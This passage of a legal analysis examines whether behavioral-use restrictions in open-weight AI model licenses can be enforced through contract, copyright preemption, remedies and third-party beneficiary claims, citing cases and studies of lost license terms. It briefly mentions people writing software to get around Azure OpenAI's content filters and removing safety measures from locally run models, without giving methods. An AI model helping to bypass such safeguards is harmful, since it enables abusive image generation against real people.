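The developer's position is weakest when the weights come from a mirror, a copy uploaded by someone else. Henderson and Lemley note that people regularly re-upload models with the license changed or missing, and that some websites let visitors use Stable Diffusion without showing them any terms. If the mirror keeps the license file, the developer can make the same arguments as for a repository. If the file is missing, the mirror gives the harasser no terms to accept.

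The developer could send the license to the owner of a mirrored copy once it had found him, but by then he would already have the model. With a complete copy of the weights, he would need nothing more from the developer, unlike Bright Data, which kept returning to X's servers after it knew the terms. Contract law also requires an exchange. A developer that controls the download gives access in return for the user's promise, but it can offer the owner of a mirrored copy only permission to use it, which he doesn't need if no copyright protects the weights.

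OpenRAIL-M's broad definition of "You" doesn't solve this problem, because a definition can't bind someone who never agreed to the license. Careful definitions do help once a contract exists. In January 2024, Meta lost a separate suit against Bright Data because its terms did not cover the collection of public posts by someone who had not logged in.

### Which parties have a contract

Suppose the harasser did click "I agree" on OtherCorp's download page. If OtherCorp wrote its own terms and included the use restrictions, his contract is with OtherCorp, which can sue him for breaking it. The developer has no contract with him, so it would have to claim as a third-party beneficiary of OtherCorp's contract.

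The developer has a better argument if OtherCorp's page displays the developer's own license. It can argue that the license is an open offer to everyone who receives the model, and that the harasser accepted the offer by clicking. The Llama 4 license supports this argument because it is worded to bind every user. The argument is plausible when the user has seen that wording, but no court has applied it to a model license.

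If OtherCorp passes the model on without any license terms, the harasser probably has no contract with anybody. The developer can sue OtherCorp for breaching the flow-down clause, but that contract doesn't bind the harasser.

Henderson and Lemley think this makes contract especially weak for open-weight models. Open-source licensors can sue people who never accepted the license for copyright infringement, but a model developer may have no copyright to enforce. Open-weight licenses also allow people to pass the model on, so copies soon reach people the developer has never dealt with.

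Courts have occasionally enforced restrictions on a product or piece of software against later holders. Henderson and Lemley doubt that this will help AI companies, because courts dislike such restrictions and there may be no property for them to attach to. Part of their argument concerns model outputs, which reach other people without a license attached. Model weights can be distributed with their license, so the developer's case is somewhat better for weights. It is still poor when OtherCorp has removed the license, since the harasser would have no warning of the restriction.

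Suing for breach becomes harder as more developers modify a model. If five developers modify it in turn and each uses its own terms, only the last one clearly has a contract with the harasser. That developer may be a hobbyist with no money for a lawsuit and no interest in one.

The developer could also try a claim for tortious interference, which lets a party to a contract sue an outsider who deliberately causes another party to break it. The claimant must show that the contract was valid, that the outsider knew of it and deliberately acted to bring about a breach, and that a breach occurred and caused damage. X brought this claim against Bright Data for selling data-collection tools to customers who had accepted X's terms. Judge Alsup first dismissed it for lack of damage, then let it proceed in November 2024 after X added evidence of harm to its complaint.

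A website that urged licensees to upload models without their licenses might face a similar claim. The harasser would not face one if he only downloaded a copy that OtherCorp had already stripped of its terms, because he didn't cause OtherCorp's breach.

### When copyright law preempts a contract

Section 301(a) of the Copyright Act bars state-law claims that assert rights equivalent to copyright in the kinds of material that copyright covers. Lawyers call this express preemption. Breach of contract is a state-law claim, so a defendant who accepted the license can still raise preemption.

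A developer can't avoid preemption merely by conceding that copyright doesn't protect its weights. Most courts hold that copyright law can preempt claims even over material it doesn't protect. Otherwise a company could use contracts to recreate the ownership that Congress had refused to give it. The Eleventh Circuit disagreed in 2004, holding that copyright law doesn't preempt a claim for taking someone's ideas because ideas fall outside copyright's subject matter. A developer could argue that the same is true of weights, though Henderson and Lemley regard the ruling as a mistaken outlier.

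Most courts decide whether a state-law right is equivalent to copyright by looking for an "extra element", something the claimant must prove that a copyright claim doesn't require. The element must make the claim different in kind, so proof that the defendant acted knowingly, for instance, isn't enough. Courts disagree about whether a promise qualifies.

In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), the Seventh Circuit enforced a license that came with a database and prohibited commercial use. The court reasoned that a simple contract between two parties is not equivalent to copyright. Many courts follow this approach. Henderson and Lemley observe that it protects almost every contract, because a contract claim always requires an agreement and a copyright claim does not.

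The Second Circuit took the opposite view in *ML Genius v. Google* (2022). Genius, which ran a website where fans transcribed song lyrics, accused Google of obtaining the transcriptions through another company and showing them in search results, in breach of the site's terms. Genius didn't own the lyrics, so it could not sue for copyright infringement. The court held that copyright law preempted the contract claim because Genius was trying to enforce a promise not to copy.

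The Ninth Circuit's approach matters to California developers, but scholars read its cases differently. Henderson and Lemley say it is "perhaps" among the courts that reject *ProCD*. Guy Rub, in *X Corp. v. Bright Data is the Decision We've Been Waiting For*, thinks its decisions tend to favor *ProCD*.

Judge Alsup avoided this disagreement by using conflict preemption, under which state law gives way if enforcing it would undermine a federal statute. X's terms prohibited people from collecting and selling posts, but the posts belonged to X's users. Enforcing that ban would let X control work that other people owned, stop copying that copyright law permits as fair use, and restrict the use of facts that Congress had left free to everyone. The judge contrasted X's standard terms, which applied to hundreds of millions of people, with a contract negotiated by two sophisticated parties. He therefore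 held that copyright law preempted the claims about copying and selling.

He left an exception for state-law claims that protect an interest distinct from copyright's, such as privacy. X tried to use the exception in the second round, which ended in the Northern District of California's decision in *X Corp. v. Bright Data Ltd* (2024). It argued that its terms protected users' privacy, kept data away from bad buyers and prevented spam. The judge accepted that these could be reasons to bring a claim, but X was not asking for relief based on any of them and was willing to let others copy the posts if they paid.

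Rub had argued for conflict preemption before the ruling, which he welcomed. He thinks courts should ask whether a contract defeats copyright's purposes instead of spending effort on whether it resembles copyright. He would consider what interest the contract serves and how seriously it interferes with the federal copyright system, as the Second Circuit did in a 2020 case about a celebrity's right to control his identity. Rub would treat negotiated contracts more generously than standard ones, because negotiation shows real consent. But he doubted that Alsup's decision would settle the question, since platforms had reasonable counterarguments and LinkedIn had eventually enforced its user agreement against a company that collected its data.

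A later ruling in the same federal district favored the contract claim. Reddit had sued Anthropic for collecting posts to train Claude, in breach of a ban on commercial scraping. On March 30, 2026, Judge Trina Thompson held that copyright law did not preempt Reddit's claims and sent the case back to state court, according to Crowell's *Northern District of California Court Holds State Tort and Contract Claims Not* (2026). She found that Reddit's agreement added obligations to those of copyright law, which supplied the "extra element" a claim needs to avoid preemption. According to the firm, she relied on that test rather than asking, as Alsup had, whether the claims conflicted with federal policy.

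In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit decided a dispute between Amazon and Perplexity over automated access to Amazon's site. The law firm ZwillGen notes that the judges left Amazon free to regulate access through its terms of service. But the case concerned the federal anti-hacking law, so it doesn't resolve the disagreement about copyright preemption.

### Bans on harassment, commercial use and competition

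A ban on harassment has the best chance of surviving copyright preemption. Henderson and Lemley expect courts to see many responsible-use terms as different in kind from copyright, because they restrict harmful conduct rather than copying. They compare these terms to a claim by surfers who sued Abercrombie & Fitch for using a photograph of them in an advertising campaign. The Ninth Circuit allowed the claim because it concerned the commercial use of the surfers' identities rather than just republishing the photograph.

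The Glider ruling also helps the developer here. The Ninth Circuit thought that harassment infringes none of a copyright owner's exclusive rights. If that is right, a contractual right to stop harassment can hardly be equivalent to copyright.

Conflict preemption makes the outcome less certain. Henderson and Lemley warn that if other courts adopt Alsup's approach, even responsible-use terms could face strong challenges, because they would let a company control material it may not own. They think such terms should survive when they address real harm to others, much as privacy claims do. Rub's version of the test supports the same result, because it distinguishes contracts that only control information from those that protect other values. X's failure in November 2024 suggests that the developer should ask for an order against the abuse, because claiming a lost licensing fee would make its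 complaint about harassment look like an excuse.

Some clauses in a list of responsible uses lack this advantage. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, once threatened to recover its costs from users who infringed someone else's intellectual property. Henderson and Lemley think preemption would be a serious obstacle to such a contract claim, because the claim would let a company sue over the infringement of others' rights.

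A ban on commercial use has a precedent in *ProCD*, which enforced one. Courts often hold that express preemption does not bar a promise to pay, and Henderson and Lemley compare a free license for noncommercial use to a requirement that businesses pay. They are less confident about the Second Circuit. Under conflict preemption, a licensor's wish to be paid may even count against it, as it did against X. They add that a developer who wants money could charge for commercial use, whereas a flat ban can exclude competitors no matter what they would pay.

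The Reddit decision gives this kind of ban some support in California. But Reddit was also protecting access to its own site, and it alleged that Anthropic had bypassed technical safeguards. An open-weight developer has already handed over the file and wants to control its later use.

Bans on using a model to train competitors are the most vulnerable. A common way to build a smaller model is to train it on a larger model's answers, a method called distillation. Henderson and Lemley think a ban on this closely matches *Genius*, because the larger model's developer would be using a contract to control copies of text it doesn't own. They also think such a ban would raise every concern in Alsup's first ruling. AI companies defend their own training on other people's work as fair use, while their terms would deny competitors the same defense. A court that follows *ProCD* might still enforce the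 ban if the user had validly agreed to it.

Competition law could still defeat the claim. Courts give companies wide freedom to choose their customers but are more suspicious when a company deals only with people who promise not to compete. In one case, a court refused to enforce a software copyright because the license prohibited customers from developing a competing product for 99 years.

In *Shadow Derivatives*, McCabe (2026) calls assets of this kind "contractual derivatives", meaning things people build by learning from a model. Copyright does not treat them as derivative works, but contracts reserve them to the vendor. Because these contracts give the vendor exclusive control that copyright law deliberately withheld, McCabe recommends that courts examine them more strictly, but does not propose voiding them all.

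The flow-down clause is harder to classify. Henderson and Lemley put restrictions on copying and modifying a model among the terms that courts are more likely to preempt, and this clause governs how OtherCorp distributes its version. Copyright would protect the clause better than it would protect a ban on harassment, but the clause is also more likely to be preempted. The developer can answer that OtherCorp made an extra promise to include certain terms, and a federal court has accepted a similar argument about the GPL's duty to provide source code. But Meeker (2024), in *Data Scraping Opinion Implications for AI and Open Source Copyright Issues*, suggested that Alsup's use of conflict preemption could give the defendant in that GPL case a basis for appeal.

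AI companies have a reason to avoid testing these questions in court. Many of them face lawsuits for collecting training data in breach of websites' terms, so a ruling that made standard terms easier to enforce could help the people suing them. Henderson and Lemley think this may explain why Google has not sued the companies that reportedly break its rules by collecting YouTube videos.

### What a court could award

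A contract claim without a copyright claim usually belongs in state court, where the federal rule on injury doesn't apply. But the developer would still have to prove damage. In the first Bright Data ruling, the Northern District of California held that a claimant can't sue over a breach that caused no damage, although it accepted that a claimant who can't prove an actual loss may be able to recover a token sum. X had mentioned strain on its servers and harm to its reputation but had given no supporting facts, so its claim over unauthorized access failed.

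X did better when it filed more detail. It alleged that data collectors made it buy 10–20% more server capacity than it otherwise needed, at a cost of more than $100 million a year, and still caused occasional failures. It also claimed the fees that Bright Data's customers would have paid for authorized access. The Northern District of California then allowed the access claim to proceed.

A company that runs its model on its own servers could allege similar losses. The developer in the five-party case could not, because the harasser runs the model on his own computer and the developer gave it away. Contract damages compensate the party who sues for its own losses, so the developer could not recover for the victim's distress.

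Damage to the developer's reputation is a more promising theory, but it is hard to prove. In March 2024, X lost a contract claim against the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that had collected posts for critical reports about the platform. X blamed the reports for its loss of advertisers. Rub explains that the court considered this loss unforeseeable when the nonprofit accepted X's terms in 2019. The court also saw the contract claim as essentially a defamation claim, which the First Amendment did not allow.

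Rub thinks a company could deal with foreseeability by warning users in its terms about the losses a breach may cause. Even with such a warning in a model license, the developer would still have to prove that the harassment drove customers away. That might be possible in Henderson and Lemley's example of a disinformation campaign that brings OpenAI bad headlines across the country, but it is unlikely when one person sends abusive posts to one victim.

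If the developer asks for an injunction or specific performance, the difficulty of measuring its loss helps to show that money would be inadequate. But the developer must still persuade the court that the breach harms it in some way. Meeker describes specific performance as a rare remedy that belongs mainly to contract law and is almost unknown in copyright.

A court is more likely to order a specific act that it can check. It could order OtherCorp to restore the use restrictions or remove a copy that lacks them, though this would not retrieve copies people had already downloaded. If Meta or Google terminated a user's license, the company could ask the court to order the user to delete the model, since both companies' terms require it.

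An order against the harasser would be harder to draft. A broad ban on future abusive posts would raise free-speech objections, because it would restrict what he may say before he says it. The court could instead forbid him to use this model for harassment, which is all the license covers. But his use of a home computer would be hard to monitor, and he could obey the order while sending the same abuse with another model.

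## What licensors have done about breaches

Developers have left nearly all of these legal questions untested. Henderson and Lemley found in 2025 that no creator of an open or closed model had sought money or an injunction under its terms of use. Some companies had suspended accounts on their own platforms, and some had threatened to go further. No developer was publicly known to have sued over the behavioral terms of an open-weight license by December 2026, though a private settlement or a small state-court claim could easily go unnoticed.

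Developers have also disclosed little about how they respond to breaches short of suing. In 2023, researchers at Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) reviewed the policies of ten leading developers. All ten published their lists of permitted and forbidden uses, but only three disclosed how they enforced them, according to CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024). Only two gave users any justification when they took action.

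### Sexual images made with Stable Diffusion

Henderson and Lemley regard sexual images made without the subject's consent as a perfect test case. Almost every open image generator has license terms that would cover such images. The license for Stable Diffusion 2, for example, bans using the model to harass people or to spread false content in order to harm them. People have modified such models to make these images, yet Henderson and Lemley found no private lawsuit against those people. They did find a suit by San Francisco's city attorney, who relied on other law rather than the license terms.

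That suit weakens the excuse that abusers are too hard to find. The city sued people who ran websites as a business, and a developer could have looked for the same people. Stability AI responded to the problem by filtering explicit images out of the training data for its Stable Diffusion 2 model, but this did not affect the copies of earlier versions that people already had.

### Llama in Chinese and American defense work

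Meta's license for its Llama models faced a more public test in November 2024. The Reuters story *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (Pomfret and Pang, 2024) described a paper by six Chinese researchers, some of them at institutes of the Academy of Military Science, the Chinese army's main research body. They had adapted a Llama model with 13 billion parameters into ChatBIT, a tool for gathering intelligence and supporting military decisions. A separate paper by two researchers at a state aviation company described using Llama 2 to train strategies for jamming enemy electronics from aircraft.

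Meta's policy banned military use, and its director of public policy, Molly Montgomery, called any use by the Chinese army "unauthorized and contrary to our acceptable use policy". Nobody reported that Meta had taken legal action. Pomfret and Pang wrote that Meta had few ways to enforce its terms because anyone could get the models. Meta would also have had to sue researchers employed by a foreign military, who might claim immunity in an American court and could ignore the court's judgment in China.

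It is also unclear how much harm there was to sue over. The Chinese researchers did not disclose whether ChatBIT was in service, and Reuters could not confirm its capabilities. The researchers had used only 100,000 military dialogue records, which Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, called "a drop in the ocean". It is also uncertain which license applied, because Pomfret and Pang identified the underlying model as Llama 2 but dated its release to February 2023, when Meta released the first Llama under different terms.

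The following Monday, Meta announced it was opening Llama to US agencies working on defense and national security, and to their contractors. Clegg (2024), in *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI*, named 14 companies as partners, including Lockheed Martin, Anduril and Palantir. One of them, Scale AI, was adapting Llama to help plan operations and identify adversaries' vulnerabilities. Deccan Herald's *Meta AI models to be now used for US military purposes* called the decision an exception to the acceptable use policy. Meta later extended access to US allies in Europe and Asia and to NATO and EU institutions, as it announced in *Strengthening US National Security by Making Llama Available to Key Allies* (2025).

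Meta did this without deleting the ban, because a licensor can give one user permission to do what its license forbids everyone else. The ban still appears in the policy for Llama 4, which Meta released the next spring. The text is in ScanCode LicenseDB, a public database of licenses, as *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy 2025*. In its *Troubleshooting & FAQ*, Meta invites government agencies, researchers and others to write in about prohibited uses, and promises to consider each request. The invitation was still on Meta's developer site in August 2026.

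Supporters of Llama's ban on military use therefore had no guarantee that it would last. Meta's permission for Lockheed Martin does not extend to the Chinese army, so Meta kept whatever claim it had against the army. But Meta would now struggle to argue that military use in itself damages its reputation, and would have to explain why the Chinese army's use did.

Licensors can also rewrite their terms for everyone. Meta's licenses for Llama 2 and Llama 3 barred people from using the models' answers to improve other language models, and Meta dropped that ban with Llama 3.1. Stable Diffusion moved from a license with behavioral terms to an open-source one and then back, according to McDuff and colleagues. They also describe how the publisher of Dolma, a large collection of training text, removed the behavioral terms from its license, which allowed the publisher to release models trained on Dolma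 under Apache 2.0.

### Lawsuits over hosted services and advertising

Companies have sued over abusive AI images when they could rely on something other than a model license. In December 2024 Microsoft sued unnamed people in federal court in Virginia. It accused them of stealing customers' access keys to its Azure OpenAI Service, writing software to get around the service's filters, and selling access to others, who used it to make harmful images. Microsoft later named four defendants, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam, and said the images included sexual ones of celebrities.

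Microsoft relied mainly on federal anti-hacking law, the copyright statute's ban on bypassing technical protections, and trademark and racketeering law. It also brought claims under Virginia law for trespass to its computers and interference with its contracts. None of these claims required proof that the defendants had accepted Microsoft's terms.

An open-weight developer could not easily copy this approach. In 2021 the Supreme Court held that a person with lawful access to a computer system does not violate the federal hacking statute merely by using that access for a forbidden purpose. Stealing a key to someone else's server is still hacking, but Henderson and Lemley think removing a filter from a model on one's own computer is not, because the developer has already handed over the whole model.

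They also expect claims under the ban on bypassing protections to fail, and the Copyright Office's position is that getting around a model's safety training does not violate that ban. A trespass claim in California requires damage to the claimant's property or legal interest in it, and the harasser in the five-party case never accesses the developer's computers.

In June 2025, Meta sued Joy Timeline HK Limited in Hong Kong, relying on its advertising rules rather than a model license. Joy Timeline makes the CrushAI "nudify" apps, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes. Meta had repeatedly removed ads for the apps, and it accused the company of evading its ad review to place more. Joy Timeline had to accept Meta's rules to advertise, so Meta could identify the company and had a direct agreement with it. A win would keep the ads off Facebook and Instagram but would not stop anyone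 from using the apps.

Data owners have also sued competitors that had signed contracts with them. Fastcase, a legal publisher, sued the legal AI company Alexi over a license that limited how Alexi could use Fastcase's case law database. Fastcase alleges that Alexi used the data to train a commercial research product and gave customers direct access to the cases, according to Proskauer's *Data License Restrictions in the AI Spotlight* (2025). Alexi denied any breach. Unlike most developers that give their models away to strangers, Fastcase knew who had signed its license and had a business to protect.

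### Removals by hosting sites

Hosting sites decide what they host, so they can remove a model without going to court or showing that anyone breached its license. In 2022 Hugging Face disabled downloads of GPT-4chan, a text model that a YouTuber had trained on posts from an extremist message board and used to run bots there. He had built it from a model under the Apache 2.0 license, which has no behavioral terms.

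Developers can ask for removals too. After Meta's first Llama model leaked online in 2023, the company sent copyright notices to sites that hosted the weights or a tool for downloading them. It was trying to control who could get the model, which was then meant only for approved researchers.

Other companies can put pressure on a host. Civitai, a site for sharing image models, banned models made to depict real people in May 2025 after payment companies objected to some of its content. The ban probably did more against fake sexual images than any license had, since many people used such models to make them. But the news site 404 Media later reported that users had copied more than 5,000 of the removed models to Hugging Face.

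### How license terms get lost

Several research teams have measured whether license terms carry over when people reuse models. In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) searched GitHub, the largest code-sharing site, for Python programs that named any of 9,112 popular Hugging Face models. They analyzed the code to confirm that each program loaded the model, then compared the model's license with the licenses in the program's files.

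Of 362,424 links between a model and an application, 128,568 (35.5%) had conflicting licenses. In 109,214 of those, an application under a permissive license such as MIT used a model under a specialized machine-learning license, which often restricts use. Only 0.4% of applications using such models kept a license of the same kind.

These figures probably overstate how often people break a flow-down clause. A programmer can put an MIT license on their own code and have the program fetch the model from Hugging Face, where the original terms are attached. Since the programmer never passes on the weights, the duty to pass on the restrictions may not apply. The result also depends on what counts as a conflict. When Jewitt and colleagues applied the rules behind the European Commission's licensing tool, which cover these newer licenses poorly, the conflict rate was only 3.2%. They calculated that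 choosing a compatible license would fix 86.4% of the conflicts, which suggests that people are more often careless than defiant.

Modified models are closer to OtherCorp's situation. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, analyzed 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and used their labels to connect modified models to the ones they came from. Licenses tended to become more permissive from one generation to the next. Models under the Llama 3 license, for example, generally came earlier in a family than models under Apache 2.0. Laufer and colleagues suggest that developers' preference for open source outweighs the pressure to comply with licenses. This remains a hypothesis because the labels don't show why someone changed a license or whether they had permission.

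A model may also be labeled with a license but not include its text. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) found that 95.8% of 4,077 models labeled with the MIT, Apache or BSD licenses lacked the license text. Among applications using models that did include the text and a copyright notice, only 5.75% kept the notice.

Those licenses have no behavioral terms, and developers who write their own restrictions may take more care to include them. But if people treat behavioral licenses the same way, many users will never receive the text, and a developer would find it harder to prove that those users agreed to it.

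Users can also ignore a license that remains intact, and none of these researchers measured misuse. McDuff and colleagues say that code-scanning tools can detect a licensed component in a program but are much less useful for detecting what people do with it. They suggest hidden fingerprints that identify a model, watermarks in its output, and a public forum where people could report violations. A reliable watermark would help the nonprofit in the five-party case connect the abusive posts to a model, but the nonprofit would still have to connect them to the harasser.

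### Why developers don't sue

Cost is part of the explanation, but Henderson and Lemley doubt that it is decisive. Some developers are among the world's largest companies and can afford lawyers. Some lawyers would probably take the worst cases for free, and a court might order the loser to pay legal fees. Cost is a much better explanation for a university lab or a hobbyist, who may also have no way to monitor how people use a model.

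Large developers have other reasons not to sue. A lawsuit would publicly connect the company's model with abuse and might lead people to ask why it released the weights. It could also make ordinary customers worry about vague terms when competitors offer models under Apache 2.0. Most of the benefit would go to the victim. Because the copyright and contract claims have weaknesses, the company might lose and establish that its terms are unenforceable. A ban can deter people even if no court has examined it, so the company may prefer not to test it.

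Henderson and Lemley found no lawsuits over bans on competition either, though they expect companies to enforce these long before bans on harmful use. Commercial interests would normally make a lawsuit more attractive. The answers of DeepSeek's R1 model resembled those of OpenAI's o1, but the resulting accusations of "IP theft" had not led to a suit by the time Henderson and Lemley wrote. If companies won't sue a commercial rival for breaking their terms, they are even less likely to sue for the sake of a harassment victim.

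### The case for terms that nobody enforces in court

Defenders of behavioral terms can reply that lawsuits are a poor measure of whether the terms work, because a rule that people follow produces no lawsuits. Henderson and Lemley partly agree. They think the terms can signal what a developer considers acceptable and may persuade corporate users to comply, since those users want to avoid a long lawsuit even if they would win it. They also cite research showing that people feel bound by contracts that the law wouldn't enforce. According to one news report, a prominent researcher left Google because it had trained a model on ChatGPT's answers.

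Companies with legal departments have particular reasons to comply. They may promise customers and investors in contracts that they hold valid licenses for their software, and a lawyer reviewing a new product can veto a model with unsuitable terms. Standard wording would make that review easier. *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses* (McDuff et al.) compares 77 clauses from seven licenses and reduces them to 22 common ones. Public bodies may also consider the terms when choosing a model. The paper reports that PEReN, a French government center that advises on digital regulation, prefers open models whose licenses forbid unethical uses.

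The Llama episode gives this view some support. Chinese military researchers ignored the ban, while American defense contractors worked with Meta's public permission. Large contractors had good reason to want that permission because they have government customers and reputations to protect. But nobody has counted the harmful projects that companies abandoned because of a license, and the studies of lost terms suggest that many smaller developers pay little attention to license terms.

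Meta's policy for Llama 3.2 forbids users to deliberately remove the model's safety measures and makes no exception for good-faith research, so a researcher who complies may be unable to test how easily those measures can be removed. Henderson and Lemley warn that such terms can discourage safety research without stopping bad actors, and report that AI companies have threatened researchers over results the companies disliked.

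## When an outsider may enforce someone else's contract

In the five-party case, the harasser harmed the victim but made his promise to someone else. Contract law sometimes lets an outsider enforce such a promise as a third-party beneficiary. Whether the victim qualifies depends mainly on whether the contracting parties meant to benefit her and whether letting her sue would fit their aims.

### Intended and incidental beneficiaries

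American courts usually begin with the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary of the law by a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars. Its section 302 separates intended beneficiaries, who can enforce a promise, from incidental beneficiaries, who can't. If a landowner hires a builder to put up an expensive building, the neighbor's land may rise in value. But the neighbor is only an incidental beneficiary and can't sue if the builder abandons the job.

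Under section 302, unless the parties agree otherwise, an outsider must meet two requirements to be an intended beneficiary. First, giving the outsider a right to performance must be "appropriate to effectuate the intention of the parties". Second, either the performance must pay a debt that the promisee (the person who receives the promise) owes the outsider, or the circumstances must show that the promisee intends the outsider to benefit from the performance.

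California's leading case is *Goonewardene v. ADP, LLC* (2019), in which Chief Justice Cantil-Sakauye cited two old New York cases as classic examples of contracts an outsider can enforce. In one, Fox borrowed $300 from Holly and promised to repay it to Lawrence, whom Holly owed the same amount. Lawrence could sue Fox. In the other, a dying woman left her husband the use of her house in return for his promise to leave money to her niece, and the niece could sue his estate. Both promises were to pay money to a particular person. A victim of harassment has more to prove when enforcing a license term that bans it, because the term doesn't identify a particular person.

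Since 1872, section 1559 of California's Civil Code has let an outsider enforce a contract "made expressly for the benefit of a third person" until the parties rescind it. Despite the word "expressly," the California Supreme Court has read the section as excluding only people who benefit incidentally or remotely. The contract doesn't have to name the outsider, who can belong to a class that the parties meant to benefit.

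Sharmalee Goonewardene, who worked for the travel company Altour, said it had underpaid her for years. She sued Altour and also ADP, the company that ran its payroll, as a beneficiary of the contract between them. The California Supreme Court held that an outsider must prove three things:

1. The outsider would in fact benefit from the contract.
2. Providing that benefit was "a motivating purpose of the contracting parties".
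3. Letting the outsider sue is consistent with the contract's objectives and the parties' reasonable expectations.

The second element requires more than the parties knowing that an outsider might benefit. For the third, the court judges how lawsuits by outsiders would affect what the parties were trying to achieve. The parties don't need to have thought about such lawsuits, since people making a contract rarely do.

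Goonewardene lost on the last two elements. Altour had hired ADP for its own benefit, to save money and avoid penalties. Altour could sue ADP if ADP's mistakes made Altour liable, and employees could recover their full wages from Altour. If employees could sue ADP as well, ADP would have to defend itself in wage disputes across the state and would pass the cost on to employers.

The court contrasted two of its earlier decisions. In *Lucas v. Hamm* (1961), people who lost an inheritance because of a badly drafted will could sue the lawyer who wrote it. The client had hired the lawyer mainly to benefit them and had since died, so nobody else could carry out that purpose. In *Martinez v. Socoma Companies* (1974), the federal government had paid companies to train and employ unemployed people. The government intended to help the trainees, but they couldn't sue when the jobs failed to appear.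 The contracts gave the government control over disputes and capped the companies' liability, and lawsuits by trainees would have conflicted with those terms. A court can therefore accept that a license is meant to protect victims and still refuse to let them enforce it.

### Clauses that disclaim outsiders' rights

Many contracts contain a clause headed "No Third-Party Beneficiaries". A clear one usually defeats an outsider's claim to enforce the contract. Daniel Balsam received 1,125 spam emails advertising a pornographic website and won a default judgment of $1,125,000 against the company registered as the site's owner, but he couldn't collect it. He then sued Tucows, which had registered the site's domain name and offered a service that hid its customers' identities, but such a clause defeated his claim.

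In *Balsam v. Tucows Inc.* (2010), Balsam based his claim on a term in Tucows's standard contract with ICANN, the nonprofit that oversees domain names. The term made certain holders of domain names accept liability for harmful use unless they promptly revealed who was behind it. The Ninth Circuit held that the contract's disclaimer clause unambiguously ruled out his claim.

The judges also reasoned that the ICANN contract only obliged Tucows to put the liability term into its separate agreements with people who registered domain names, and that the term was not itself a promise by Tucows to ICANN. OpenRAIL-M's flow-down clause has the same structure, because it requires OtherCorp to put the use restrictions into its own agreement. The victim would therefore do better to rely on the harasser's contract with OtherCorp than on the developer's flow-down clause.

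A specific promise can override a general disclaimer of third-party rights. In a 2004 California case, laid-off employees could enforce severance terms in the contract for the sale of their employer, even though it contained such a disclaimer. OpenRAIL-M has no disclaimer for the victim to overcome, but she would still have to show that the parties meant to benefit her.

### England and Germany

English law long barred outsiders from enforcing contracts, with limited exceptions. The Contracts (Rights of Third Parties) Act 1999 lets an outsider enforce a term if the contract expressly allows it. An outsider can also enforce a term that "purports to confer a benefit" on them, unless the contract as a whole shows that the parties didn't intend them to enforce it. In both cases, the contract must identify the outsider by name, class or description.

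When a contract doesn't mention outsiders' rights, the second route favors outsiders more than California law does. The English High Court applied it in 2003 to shipbrokers who wanted commissions promised in contracts between shipowners and charterers. The court held that once a term purports to benefit an outsider, the party resisting the claim must show that the contracting parties didn't intend the outsider to enforce it. Partly for this reason, English lawyers routinely write contracts that exclude the Act.

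In England, the victim would have difficulty showing that she belongs to a class the contract identifies. She could argue that a promise not to harass "others" identifies everyone the user might harass. The harasser would answer that a class containing the whole world isn't a class in any useful sense, and that the term restricts him without purporting to benefit anyone. Later English case law also requires the benefit to be one of the purposes of the bargain, which excludes incidental benefits much as American law does.

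Under one of two German doctrines, set out in section 328 of the Civil Code, the parties to a contract can give an outsider a direct right to performance. If the contract doesn't state whether they did, the court infers it from the circumstances, especially the contract's purpose. Refraining from something can count as performance, so in principle a promise not to harass could qualify.

The second doctrine protects outsiders who are especially exposed to one party's carelessness, such as a tenant's child injured by the landlord's defective stairs. The child can claim damages under the lease even though only the parent signed it. But courts limit this protection to people close to the contract, whose exposure the careless party could recognize when making it. A stranger who receives abuse online is unlikely to qualify, because almost anyone could be in that position.

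### Claims against the company that wrote the rules

Several claimants have sued a company because other people broke its rules. The case that most resembles a dispute over a model license is *Doe v. Wal-Mart*, which the Ninth Circuit decided in 2009. Wal-Mart's contracts with foreign suppliers included a code of conduct on pay, hours, forced labor, child labor and discrimination. Workers at factories in China, Bangladesh, Indonesia, Swaziland and Nicaragua alleged that Wal-Mart knew its suppliers often broke the code. They also alleged that only 8% of Wal-Mart's audits in 2004 were unannounced and that it pressed inspectors to produce favorable reports.

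The code stated that Wal-Mart "will undertake affirmative measures, such as on-site inspection", and the workers argued that this was a promise to monitor the factories. The court held that Wal-Mart had reserved a right to inspect without taking on a duty to do so. The sentence appeared under the heading "Right of Inspection", and the contract set out what would happen to a supplier that broke the code but no penalty for Wal-Mart if it failed to inspect.

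The workers also claimed to be beneficiaries of the suppliers' promises to Wal-Mart that they would treat workers decently. That claim failed against Wal-Mart because a beneficiary in the workers' position can sue only whoever made the promise. Wal-Mart was the only defendant in the appeal, so the court didn't decide whether the workers could have sued the suppliers under the same code.

Federal judge Jeremy Fogel came closer to that question about three weeks later in *Goddard v. Google, Inc.* (2009). Jenna Goddard said she and others lost money by clicking on fraudulent ads for mobile phone services such as ringtones. Google's policy required these advertisers to disclose their charges, and Goddard sued Google for failing to enforce it.

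Judge Fogel dismissed Goddard's claim against Google. The policy was a promise by advertisers to Google, and Google hadn't promised anyone that it would enforce it. He added that even a promise by Google to the advertisers wouldn't have helped Goddard, because a dishonest advertiser was very unlikely to have asked Google to stop the advertiser's own fraud for her benefit. But the advertisers had promised to obey the policy, and he said Goddard "might well sue them as an intended third-party beneficiary". Although this was only a remark, since no advertiser was before the court, it is the most encouraging sentence in these cases for the victim.

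People with their own contracts have done no better against platforms. According to Internet Library's summary of *Green v. America Online* (2003), a customer sued AOL after a stranger in a chat room sent him a program that froze his computer. The Third Circuit held that AOL's failure to prevent this didn't breach its member agreement. In *Noah v. AOL Time Warner, Inc.* (2003), a federal court in Virginia dismissed a Muslim subscriber's suit over harassment in AOL's chat rooms, holding that the agreement he relied on barred his contract claim. In *Newman v. Google LLC*, video creators alleged that YouTube had promised to apply its Community Guidelines to everyone but had discriminated by race. The Northern District of California dismissed their fifth amended complaint.

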